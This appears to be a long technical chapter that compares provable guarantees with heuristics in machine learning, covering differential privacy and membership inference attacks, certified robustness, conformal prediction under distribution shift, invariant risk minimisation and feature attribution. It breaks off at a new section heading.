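In a membership inference attack, someone uses a trained network to guess whether a particular record was in its training data. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the example of a medical study, where knowing that a person took part can reveal that they have the disease. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, explain that researchers concentrate on this attack because a defence that stops it also stops worse ones. An attacker who can't tell whether a record was in the data can't extract it either.

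An attack's true-positive rate is the share of members it identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. An attacker who labels everyone a member finds every member but learns nothing. Researchers therefore usually measure the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

Differential privacy limits this number. A training algorithm M has the property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set A of possible results,

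P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ

When ε is small, training gives almost the same range of results with or without any one person's record. The other constant, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions, often 0.00001. Now let D contain the record and D′ omit it, and let A be all the trained networks that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

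true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this gives the following limits:

| ε | Most members an attacker can identify |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | over 100% |

With ε = 1, even the best attack does little better than guessing. With ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, which rules out nothing. (Applying the definition with D and D′ exchanged lowers the limit to 99.97%, which is no more use to the person concerned.)

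The inequality holds for every dataset, every record and every method of attack, including methods nobody has invented yet. It also needs no prior, so it avoids the main difficulty of the harm-bound theorem by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, which fails if the prior excludes the true theory. But it protects single records, so someone with ten photographs in the training data should expect a weaker guarantee, with roughly ten times the ε.

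### Clipping and noise

The standard way to train a network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary training, each step takes a small batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which shows how changing the weights would change the error on that example. The step then moves the weights to reduce the average error. DP-SGD first clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a limit C to length C. It then adds random noise in proportion to C:

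w ← w − η [ (1/B) Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise ]

Here w stands for the weights, gᵢ is the gradient of example i, B is the batch size and η is the step size. Clipping prevents any example from moving the weights by more than ηC/B in one step, and the noise hides whether it moved them at all. The proof then adds up what all the steps could reveal, assuming an attacker sees the network after each one.

The noise reduces accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results for CIFAR-10 in which the best network with ε near 1 reached only 60% accuracy. Reaching 80% took an ε of about 8, and networks without privacy exceed 99%. Many developers would reject a loss that large, so other researchers have proposed heuristic defences meant to provide most of the privacy with a smaller loss of accuracy.

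### Five heuristics against a tuned baseline

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, retested five such defences:

- HAMP trains a network to be less confident and then replaces its confidence figures with random ones, keeping only the order of the classes.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set level.
- SELENA trains 25 networks on overlapping parts of the data. A final network then learns, for each example, the answers of networks that never saw that example.
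- Data-free distillation trains one network on the private data and a second one on synthetic images, with the first network's answers as labels.
- Self-supervised learning extracts features from unlabelled images and fits a simple classifier to them.

Earlier evaluations had reported attack success averaged over a whole dataset. Aerni and colleagues show that an average can hide a complete leak about one person, using a deliberately absurd "defence" that publishes whether one named person is in the data and protects everyone else perfectly. Its average leakage approaches zero as the dataset grows. Real networks have a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues measured the risk to each image separately, using 20,000 networks trained without any defence on random halves of CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack correctly identified a training image as a member about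 4% of the time on average, but 99.9% of the time for the most vulnerable image. The images most at risk were mislabelled or had unusual contents, such as a boat on land.

The earlier attacks had also ignored how each defence worked. HAMP hides the network's confidence, so attacks that rely on it reveal little. Aerni and colleagues instead gave the network 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image and recorded only whether it labelled each one correctly. Those results still differ between images the network has memorised and other images.

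SELENA's designers proved that the networks' outputs on a record don't reveal whether that record was in the data, as long as no other record is queried. But training the final network requires querying all of them. If the data contain a mislabelled image of a bird and a near-copy of it, networks that learned the wrong label will pass it on to the final network when queried on the copy. The designers thought such pairs unlikely, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10.

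For the new test, Aerni and colleagues planted 500 images chosen to resemble the most vulnerable ones, putting each in the training data of half of 64 networks. They adapted the attack where they saw a way to do so. They also made the comparison with DP-SGD fairer by using recent training techniques and reducing the noise until DP-SGD was about as accurate as the heuristics. None of the original evaluations had compared the heuristic with a DP-SGD network above 80% accuracy. The last two columns give the share of members the attacker identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

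| Defence | Accuracy | Standard test, all images | New test, planted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR version) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo version) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DP-SGD, most noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
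| DP-SGD, less noise | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |

On the standard test, data-free distillation looked like the safest heuristic. On the new one it was the second worst.

### Why DP-SGD won without a useful guarantee

Aerni and colleagues used DP-SGD, a principled method, as a heuristic, and its privacy guarantee can't explain its success. Its ε was about 3,558 at 88% accuracy and about 180 million at 91%, and even an ε of 8 is too high to rule anything out.

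The likelier explanation is that the theory led to controlling the right thing. A network memorises a wrongly labelled image because that image keeps producing large gradients, and clipping limits how far any one image can push the weights. RelaxLoss controls the average loss of a batch, and HAMP controls what the network reveals about its confidence, but neither limits what the network learns from one unusual record. The proof also covers a much stronger opponent than the experiment's, who saw only the finished network, so real leakage can be far below the bound.

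This is good evidence for designing a defence around a theory, but it comes from one dataset, and the advantage disappeared at higher accuracy. When Aerni and colleagues reduced the noise further to reach 91.8% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked 63.2%, and SELENA was both more accurate and more private. They suspect that no method can protect unusual images at that level of accuracy, because classifying rare cases correctly may require memorising similar ones. All the leakage figures are also minimum estimates. No attack adapted to DP-SGD was known to beat the standard one, but someone may yet find one that does.

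Later work on image generators supports the same conclusion. *DIME* (2026) introduced a stronger membership attack on diffusion models and tested it and four others on a model trained on 1,000 photographs of faces. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacks identified between 10.2% and 22.4% of members without a defence. With DP-SGD, they identified at most 1.8% at ε values of 1, 4 and 10, even though the formal limit on this share at an ε of 10 is far above 100%.

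### Is the threat realistic?

Jebreel and Sánchez think researchers have exaggerated what the strongest membership attack can do. Ordinary measures against overfitting weaken the attack and make the network more accurate, and starting from a pretrained network helps further. Jebreel and Sánchez also object to tests in which half the candidates are members. Suppose an attack correctly flags 2% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, about 95% of those flagged are members. If only one in a hundred is a member, the attack flags two members and about ten non-members among 10,000 candidates, so only about 17% of those flagged are members.

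This point is strong for the average person but weaker for the people most at risk. With the same one-in-a-hundred odds, an attack that finds a particular record 99.9% of the time is correct about 91% of the time when it names that record. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that networks which generalise well still expose training examples that are outliers, noisy or hard to classify. The paper nevertheless suggests using heuristics where accuracy is critical and a developer would choose a loose ε anyway.

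One newer heuristic adds noise only for the vulnerable examples. Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2024) report in *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* that this cut privacy risk on CIFAR-10 at least tenfold without losing accuracy. However, they used the same attack to find the vulnerable examples and to test the defence, so an attacker using another method might find examples left unprotected.

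### A heuristic on top of a proof

Modi and colleagues combined the two approaches. After each pass through the data, their filter scores every example by the largest entry in its gradient and drops the five highest-scoring examples in each class. Such filters usually invalidate a privacy proof, because removing one person's record can change which other records survive. Here the score depends only on the example and the current network, and Modi and colleagues prove that two datasets differing by one record before filtering still differ by at most one afterwards. The usual proof therefore applies at every step, with the same ε.

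The filter was tested with privacy audits, which attack many trained networks and use the privacy inequality to calculate the smallest ε that could explain the attacker's success. For DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 10, the most successful of three audits gave a lower bound on ε of 2.93 without the filter and 0 with it. The attack that identified 28.5% of the planted members under HAMP identified 0.95% when the filter was the only defence.

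Modi and colleagues then defeated the filter with a hypothetical attacker who knows its settings and can dictate gradients directly. The attacker plants 500 records that push the weights one way and 600 that push slightly less hard the other way, so that together they cancel out. The filter removes the 500 and leaves the 600 exposed, which raised the measured ε for the whole group from 4.43 to 27.26. Modi and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with ordinary images, and a developer can usually stop outsiders from dictating gradients. But a developer who was wrong about that would still have the proved limit of 10 for each record, whereas a HAMP user had no proved limit to rely on once the attack adapted.

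### Defences against altered images

An image classifier can give a wrong answer after changes too small for a person to notice. Attackers usually find these changes by following the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels. Many early defences made that gradient useless, for instance by adding a processing step that has no gradient, and they did well against the usual attacks. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner adapted their attacks to a group of recent defences, often by replacing such a step with a smooth approximation, and broke most of them.

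Adversarial training has lasted much better. It trains the network on the worst alterations that an attack can find:

choose w to minimise the average, over training examples, of max loss(w, x + d, y) for ‖d‖ ≤ r

Here d is the alteration, r is the largest size allowed and y is the correct label. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with a few gradient steps, and the method comes with no guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) stresses this lack of a guarantee and cites adaptive attacks that defeat the method. Stronger attacks have lowered the scores of particular versions, but none has made the approach useless.

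Aerni and colleagues point out that computer security often works this way. The AES cipher has no proof of security, yet engineers prefer it to much slower schemes that have one. This is a fair argument for the few heuristics that capable people have tried hard to break, but not for a new defence that only its inventors have attacked.

### Randomised smoothing

Some defences do come with a proof, called a certificate, that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer. The most widely used is randomised smoothing. Lécuyer and colleagues derived an early version from differential privacy, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the sharp form in 2019. Take any classifier f. The smoothed classifier adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, asks f for a label, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. If f gives that label with probability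 p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, no alteration shorter than R can change the smoothed answer:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, such a variable is below 2.33 with probability 0.99, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

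An attacker who alters the image by a distance r moves every noisy copy by r, and the new cloud of copies still overlaps the old one. In the worst case, p₁ falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ) and p₂ rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ). The two become equal at distance R, which is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16, when σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01. The proof makes no assumption about how f works or how the attacker searches.

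The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, which typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image. The number of runs also limits the radius. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is above 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.60 at σ = 0.5. Ten times as many runs raise the radius only to 1.91. The network f also has to classify noisy images well, and training it to do so can lower its accuracy on clean ones.

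Lin and colleagues avoid most of the sampling. Their method runs the network once, treats it as linear near the image and approximates the noisy predictions with a simple distribution. On small devices it was up to 494 times faster. They give a theoretical justification for the certificates, but the confidence interval covers only the error from taking finitely many samples from the simple distribution. It doesn't cover the difference between that distribution and the network's actual noisy predictions. Approximate posteriors create the same difficulty for Bayesian guarantees.

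### How much accuracy a proof costs

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. By 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), Hong, Kundu and colleagues vary the noise from pixel to pixel and report relative gains in certified accuracy of up to 182.6% at larger radii.

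Certificates and adversarial training should be compared under the same limit on the attacker. A common limit on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on a 0–255 scale. Under that limit, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) used adversarial training to reach 74% accuracy against a standard set of strong attacks. The best certified accuracy that Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported was about 40%, for a network built to be easy to certify.

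These are different networks, so the 34-point gap isn't simply the accuracy lost by requiring a proof. A better attack may break some of the images in the 74%. Some images without a certificate are probably safe, because a certificate is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. A developer who expects today's attacks would choose adversarial training, but one who has to plan for better attacks can count only on the 40%.

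### Alterations outside the certificate

A certificate covers only alterations within its radius. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and a radius of 1.16 covers faint noise that changes every value by about 5 levels out of 255. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, which is an alteration of length 1.73 and falls outside the radius. A sticker on a road sign is much further outside. A wrong answer can also have a valid certificate, because the certificate guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same within the radius.

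Attackers can also exploit the difference between real numbers and the rounded ones that computers use. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, Voráček and Hein (2023) constructed a classifier with a certified radius of 1.26, even though a change of size 0.8 altered its answer. The proof assumes that noisy copies of two nearby images overlap. After rounding, the last digits of a noisy value can reveal which image it came from, and their classifier used that information. They also repaired the method, and the certificates barely changed for the ordinary image classifiers they tested, so the flaw matters mainly if someone builds a classifier to exploit it.

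### Correct proofs, faulty code

In privacy, ordinary programming errors have done more damage. Tramèr and colleagues audited a variant of DP-SGD whose inventors had published its code and reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with a proved ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the previous best. They trained 100,000 networks on the standard digits and another 100,000 with one mislabelled digit added. Their attack classified the extra digit as part of the training data for 4.9% of the networks trained with it and 0.17% of those trained without it. If ε had been 0.21, the first figure could not have been above 0.22%. Allowing for chance, the real ε was at least 2.79.

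The proof was sound, but the code added too little noise. The code averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 examples, which divided each gradient by 4,096 before clipping. It then divided by 4,096 again when it set the noise, which made the noise 4,096 times too weak. The inventors accepted the finding and began correcting the error. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other code. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes a widely copied example program that reused a random seed, so different weights could receive the same noise.

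Such errors are common. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations, even though they stopped at the first bug in each implementation. One function made a cleaned copy of the data and then computed its result from the original. Another could set the noise to zero. In Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, the size of the dataset leaked into training, which matters when the dataset is small.

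Their method takes much less computation than training 200,000 networks. It runs the code on two datasets that differ by one record and forces the random outputs to be identical in both runs. Any step that should be independent of the data must then behave the same way in both, and the inputs to the noise must not differ by more than the limit declared in the code. A developer can run this check after every change to the program.

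These audits were possible because the proofs gave precise guarantees. A claimed ε of 0.21 implies a limit on how well any attack can do, so a single attack that exceeds the limit can refute the claim. HAMP came with no specific limit, so a leak of 28.5% is disappointing but doesn't contradict any guarantee. But an audit that finds no violation doesn't show that the code is correct, because a better attack might still find one.

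### Are Bayesian networks robust to attack?

People can also expect more from a theorem than it proves. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Wicker et al., 2020) analyzes Bayesian networks in the limit of unlimited data and extremely large networks. Images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and attackers exploit the directions that lead out of that part. Each network in the posterior has a gradient in those directions, but in the limit these gradients average to zero over the posterior, so the average gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. Experiments on small pictures of digits and clothing, with both HMC and variational inference, seemed to confirm that Bayesian networks resist such attacks.

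The theorem covers attacks that use gradients. It doesn't rule out harmful alterations, and the defences broken in 2018 had also left attackers without a useful gradient. The theorem describes a limit that no real network reaches.

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested the claim. They found that fairly simple attacks succeeded against Bayesian networks trained with either the best approximate methods or HMC, and they identified conceptual and experimental errors in earlier work that had reported robustness. These results remove the reason for expecting practical Bayesian networks to be safe from attack, though they don't refute the theorem. In their tests, systems that use a Bayesian network's uncertainty to detect altered images also failed when attacked. A car that brakes when its network is unsure could therefore misread an altered sign and get no warning.

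## Conformal prediction, invariant learning and feature attribution

If no attacker is searching for the worst case, a guarantee might still be useful when its assumptions hold only roughly. Researchers have examined this for three methods that are derived from theory and have simpler alternatives. Conformal prediction turns a network's output into a set of possible answers. Invariant risk minimisation trains a network to ignore cues that would mislead it in other settings. Axiomatic feature attribution measures how much each input contributed to an answer.

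### Conformal prediction and temperature scaling

Developers often correct an overconfident network with temperature scaling. The network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant T before the conversion, and the developer fits T on labelled examples kept out of training. If two classes have scores of 3 and 0, a T of 2 lowers the confidence from 95% to 82%. Guo and colleagues found that this worked very well on familiar data, but no theorem guarantees that the corrected confidence will be right.

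Conformal prediction uses the held-out examples differently. Its usual version has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled examples, the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the network did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
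4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the position is 0.9 × 100, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the output includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A clear scan might get one diagnosis and a blurred scan three. The theorem is

probability that the set contains the correct label ≥ 1 − α

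The proof set out in *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses only the ranks of the scores. If the new case and the other 99 are in random order, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the correct label whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. The proof holds whether the network is an ensemble, a Bayesian network or a very bad model, though a very bad model will produce large sets.

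The one real assumption is that the cases, old and new, are equally likely to come in any order, which statisticians call exchangeability. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but electricity readings from a city with growing demand don't, because the newest reading is more likely than the others to be the highest.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the correct answer. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that if new data come from a different population, coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the old population and the new one. This distance is the most that the probability of any event can differ between the two populations, including the event that the set contains the correct answer. If coverage was 90% on the old population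 and the distance is 0.2, the guarantee for the new one drops to 70%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that lets the developer give recent calibration cases more weight. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. They also show that the bound can use the distance between the scores rather than between the data themselves. A new scanner that tints every image may put the two sets of images at a distance of nearly 1, but the scores will hardly change if the network ignores the tint.

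The bound is hard to use as a forecast, because estimating the distance between two populations of images from samples is impractical. The distance between scores is easier to estimate, but doing so requires correct labels for the new data, and anyone who has those can measure coverage directly. The bound also holds for any event, so a network that was right in 90% of old cases will be right in at least 70% of new ones at a distance of 0.2, with or without conformal prediction. Conformal prediction provides a reliable starting figure of 90%.

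Coverage can fall much less than the bound allows. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a language model on school mathematics and tested it on other subjects. Coverage stayed above the bound throughout, and well above it on graduate-level science questions. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) constructs a case where the total variation bound guarantees nothing but a finer measure of distance still allows a 90% guarantee.

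They can also be enormous. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used records from a supply chain before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models were boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees built one after another. Lee trained them on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from February to July, and tested them on later records. The target was 90%, and each figure is an average over 50 models:

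| What the models predicted | Coverage, February to July | Coverage after July |
|---|---|---|
| Sales group | 84% | 12% |
| Payment terms | 91% | 14% |
| Shipping conditions | 94% | 22% |
| Shipping point | 91% | 73% |
| Plant | 92% | 81% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95% | 84% |
| Delivery terms, per sale | 96% | 87% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The models for sales groups and shipping conditions relied most on the sales document number, and nearly all the later numbers were new. The distance between old and new records was therefore probably close to 1, so a coverage of 12% doesn't contradict the theorem. But the theorem couldn't distinguish these tasks from the sales office task, where coverage wasn't harmed over the same months. Standard tests detected a distribution shift on all eight tasks, and the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. On the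 worst tasks, the prediction sets shrank as coverage collapsed, so a user who took small sets as a sign of certainty would have trusted them more. In the engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, which included conformal methods, coverage was also far below target under severe shift.

Lee restored much of the coverage with a method that adjusts the threshold as correct answers come in. The sets for sales groups then contained between 74% and 89% of all 459 groups, so they narrowed down the answer very little. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the network's own guesses as labels for the new data. This also reduces the loss of coverage but makes the sets larger.

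Even without a shift, the 90% coverage is an average over cases. Suppose nine patients in ten have a common condition, with coverage of 98%, and the tenth has a rare one, with coverage of 18%. The average is still 90%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested several methods on mixtures of clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. All reached 90% on average, but they differed in how well they covered the less reliable predictions. A hospital can calibrate each group of patients separately, and the theorem then holds within each group, but the hospital must know the groups beforehand and have enough labelled cases in each. It needs at least nine cases per group for a 90% target and at least 999 for a 99.9% target. With fewer, the prediction set must include every label.

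### Invariant risk minimisation and ordinary training

Conformal prediction leaves the network as it is. A more ambitious approach is to train the network to stay accurate under a shift. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with photographs of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly on sand. A network can do well on these by learning the colour of the ground, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. Cows have the same shape in both countries, even though the link between cows and grass varies.

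Ordinary training pools the two collections and loses this information. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps them apart as "environments". It looks for a representation Φ, a way of summarising the input, for which one classifier w is the best choice in every environment:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must also minimise Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the constraint with a quantity that has one measurable cause and one measurable effect. In an environment where the noise in the quantity has a variance of 10, the best prediction from both gives the cause a weight of 0.09 and the effect 0.91. In one where the variance is 20, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95, so no single rule using both is best in both environments. The best prediction from the cause alone gives it a weight of 1 in each environment, so it satisfies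 the constraint.

The constraint is too hard to enforce in a large network, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇ Rₑ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Now Φ is the whole network and w multiplies its output. The gradient is zero if rescaling the output would not reduce the loss in that environment. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, a rule that is invariant across enough sufficiently varied training environments is invariant across all environments. They acknowledged that they had no such proof for non-linear models. Their main test used coloured digits whose colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% in testing. Ordinary training got 17% of the test digits right, and their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), got 67%. The best possible rule that ignores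 colour gets 75%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who developed IRM, later tested it against ordinary training under equal conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image collections, each with several environments. They compared nine methods, holding out one environment at a time for testing, and trained 45,900 networks. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

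On the coloured digits, one of the seven collections, the result depended on which data the researchers used to choose settings such as λ. When they used data from the training environments, ordinary training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%, averaged over the hidden environments. When they used data from the hidden environment itself, ordinary training scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. IRM could find the right rule, but only with labelled data that a developer preparing for an unknown shift doesn't have.

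### Why the derivation fails for neural networks

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) divides the hidden features of an input into invariant ones, such as the animal's shape, and environmental ones, such as the ground. In the linear case, IRM recovers the right rule if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, a rule that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than the right rule. This can happen in practice, because a benchmark may have only three training environments while landscapes can differ in hundreds of ways.

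In the non-linear case, adding training environments doesn't solve the problem unless they cover nearly all the inputs the network will receive. The proof constructs a network that follows the right rule on inputs resembling the training environments and behaves like an ordinary network everywhere else. For example, it would classify a cow by its shape in a familiar pasture but by the ground on a beach. With 1,000 environmental features, this network can differ from the right rule on fewer than one training example in a trillion, so neither the loss nor the penalty would reveal the flaw. If the environmental cues reverse in a sufficiently different environment, the network misclassifies almost everything.

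The theorem shows that such a network exists and that the objective can't rule it out, but not that training will find it. On the coloured digits, training found something better. Still, the guarantee was the reason to prefer IRM, and it doesn't extend to the networks people use. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, also found that the penalty used in practice differs enough from the original constraint that training with it can miss simple invariances and do worse than ordinary training.

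Results from 2025 and 2026 are broadly similar to earlier ones. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a better-tuned version of ordinary training that beat all recent methods on DomainBed. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and about 86% for the better newer methods. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for IRM when photographs were the hidden environment. These benchmarks may favor ordinary training, since many of them seem to lack the reversals of misleading cues that IRM was designed to handle.

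Theorists have meanwhile clarified what the method needs. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that the direct causes of a quantity are only the smallest of several invariant sets of variables, and that even this holds only under two separate conditions on the environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, assuming a related problem is hard, no fast algorithm can find the invariant structure in some cases where the data determine it. The choice of environments also matters in practice. In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025), IRM's score on the coloured digits rose from 66.8% to 72.2% when the misleading colour rates in the two training environments were 20% and 80% instead of 10% and 20%. At 80%, colour is usually misleading during training, so the developer has in effect shown the network the shift.

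*Against All Likelihood* (2026) still defends the principle, comparing it to seeking a second medical opinion. The principle seems reasonable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that ordinary training and its rivals all make assumptions about unseen environments, and that nobody can test these assumptions in advance.

### Attribution from axioms

A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a network may want to know whether the diagnosis depends on the tissue or on a watermark in the corner of the X-ray. Feature attribution methods address this by assigning a number to each input feature. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly.

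Two popular methods have a more elaborate justification. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a network, as in the widely used SHAP software, they add the features one at a time, record how much each changes the output, and average over all possible orders. Features not yet added take values from a baseline, such as the training data. Integrated gradients instead follow a straight line from a baseline input b to the actual input x and add up the gradient along the way:

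attribution of feature j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + t(x − b)) dt

Both methods satisfy two axioms:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

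Shapley's original axioms also give equal shares to interchangeable members and nothing to a member who never makes a difference. He proved in 1953 that only one division satisfies them all. This uniqueness makes the method look like the correct one for dividing up a total, but not for other tasks.

Suppose a loan model's only input is income. The model gives an approval probability of 0.7 at the applicant's income, which is 1 on some scale, and 0.2 at the baseline of 0. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.5. The applicant wants to know whether earning a little more would help, but the attribution is 0.5 whether the probability is still rising at 1 or peaked at 0.9 and is now falling. If the two probabilities were equal, the attribution would be zero, even if a tiny change in income made a large difference to the probability.

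Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this happens generally. They consider a user who has to decide between two descriptions of how a model behaves near an input, such as "rising" and "falling", from the attribution alone. For any complete and linear method,

guaranteed true-positive rate ≤ worst-case false-positive rate

A feature attribution can be no better than a coin toss for inferring how a model behaves near an input. The theorem requires a baseline that includes points outside the input's neighbourhood, and models flexible enough to form simple bent lines, which ordinary neural networks are. The proof keeps the model unchanged near the input and bends it farther away to give the attribution any desired value. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the input can therefore have identical attributions.

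This is a worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether the methods could identify if raising a feature would increase the output and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

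The gradient has its own guarantee for very small changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and running the model on each version. If a watermark covers ten pixels and the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of cases where a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this isn't practical for a whole image.

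People have relied on the axiomatic methods for serious questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from the axioms.

SHAP can still be useful as a heuristic. For his supply-chain models, Lee computed the share of total attribution that went to the top feature. Across the eight tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the later loss of coverage, though the sales-office task had a high share and lost no coverage. With neural networks instead of boosted trees, the correlation was 0.43, which could easily be chance. The evidence for this use is the measured correlation, and it would be just as strong if SHAP satisfied no axioms.

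### Repairing the three guarantees

Suppose a hospital using all three methods buys a new scanner. It can restore the conformal guarantee for the new population by labelling 99 scans from the new machine and computing a new threshold. It could also use those scans to refit a temperature, but the result would have no guarantee. Until it has the labels, the total variation bound at least relates the size of the shift to the possible loss of coverage.

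The hospital would need data from more hospitals for invariant training. Even in the linear case, it couldn't tell when it had enough, because nobody knows how many features vary between hospitals. For a neural network, the extra hospitals would need to have scanners much like the new one, and ordinary training on the same data would probably do well too.

More data wouldn't help with attribution, because the axioms hold exactly on both the old scanner and the new one. To find out whether the diagnosis depends on the watermark, the hospital has to change the watermark and run the network again.

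## What equal test scores can show about rare failures

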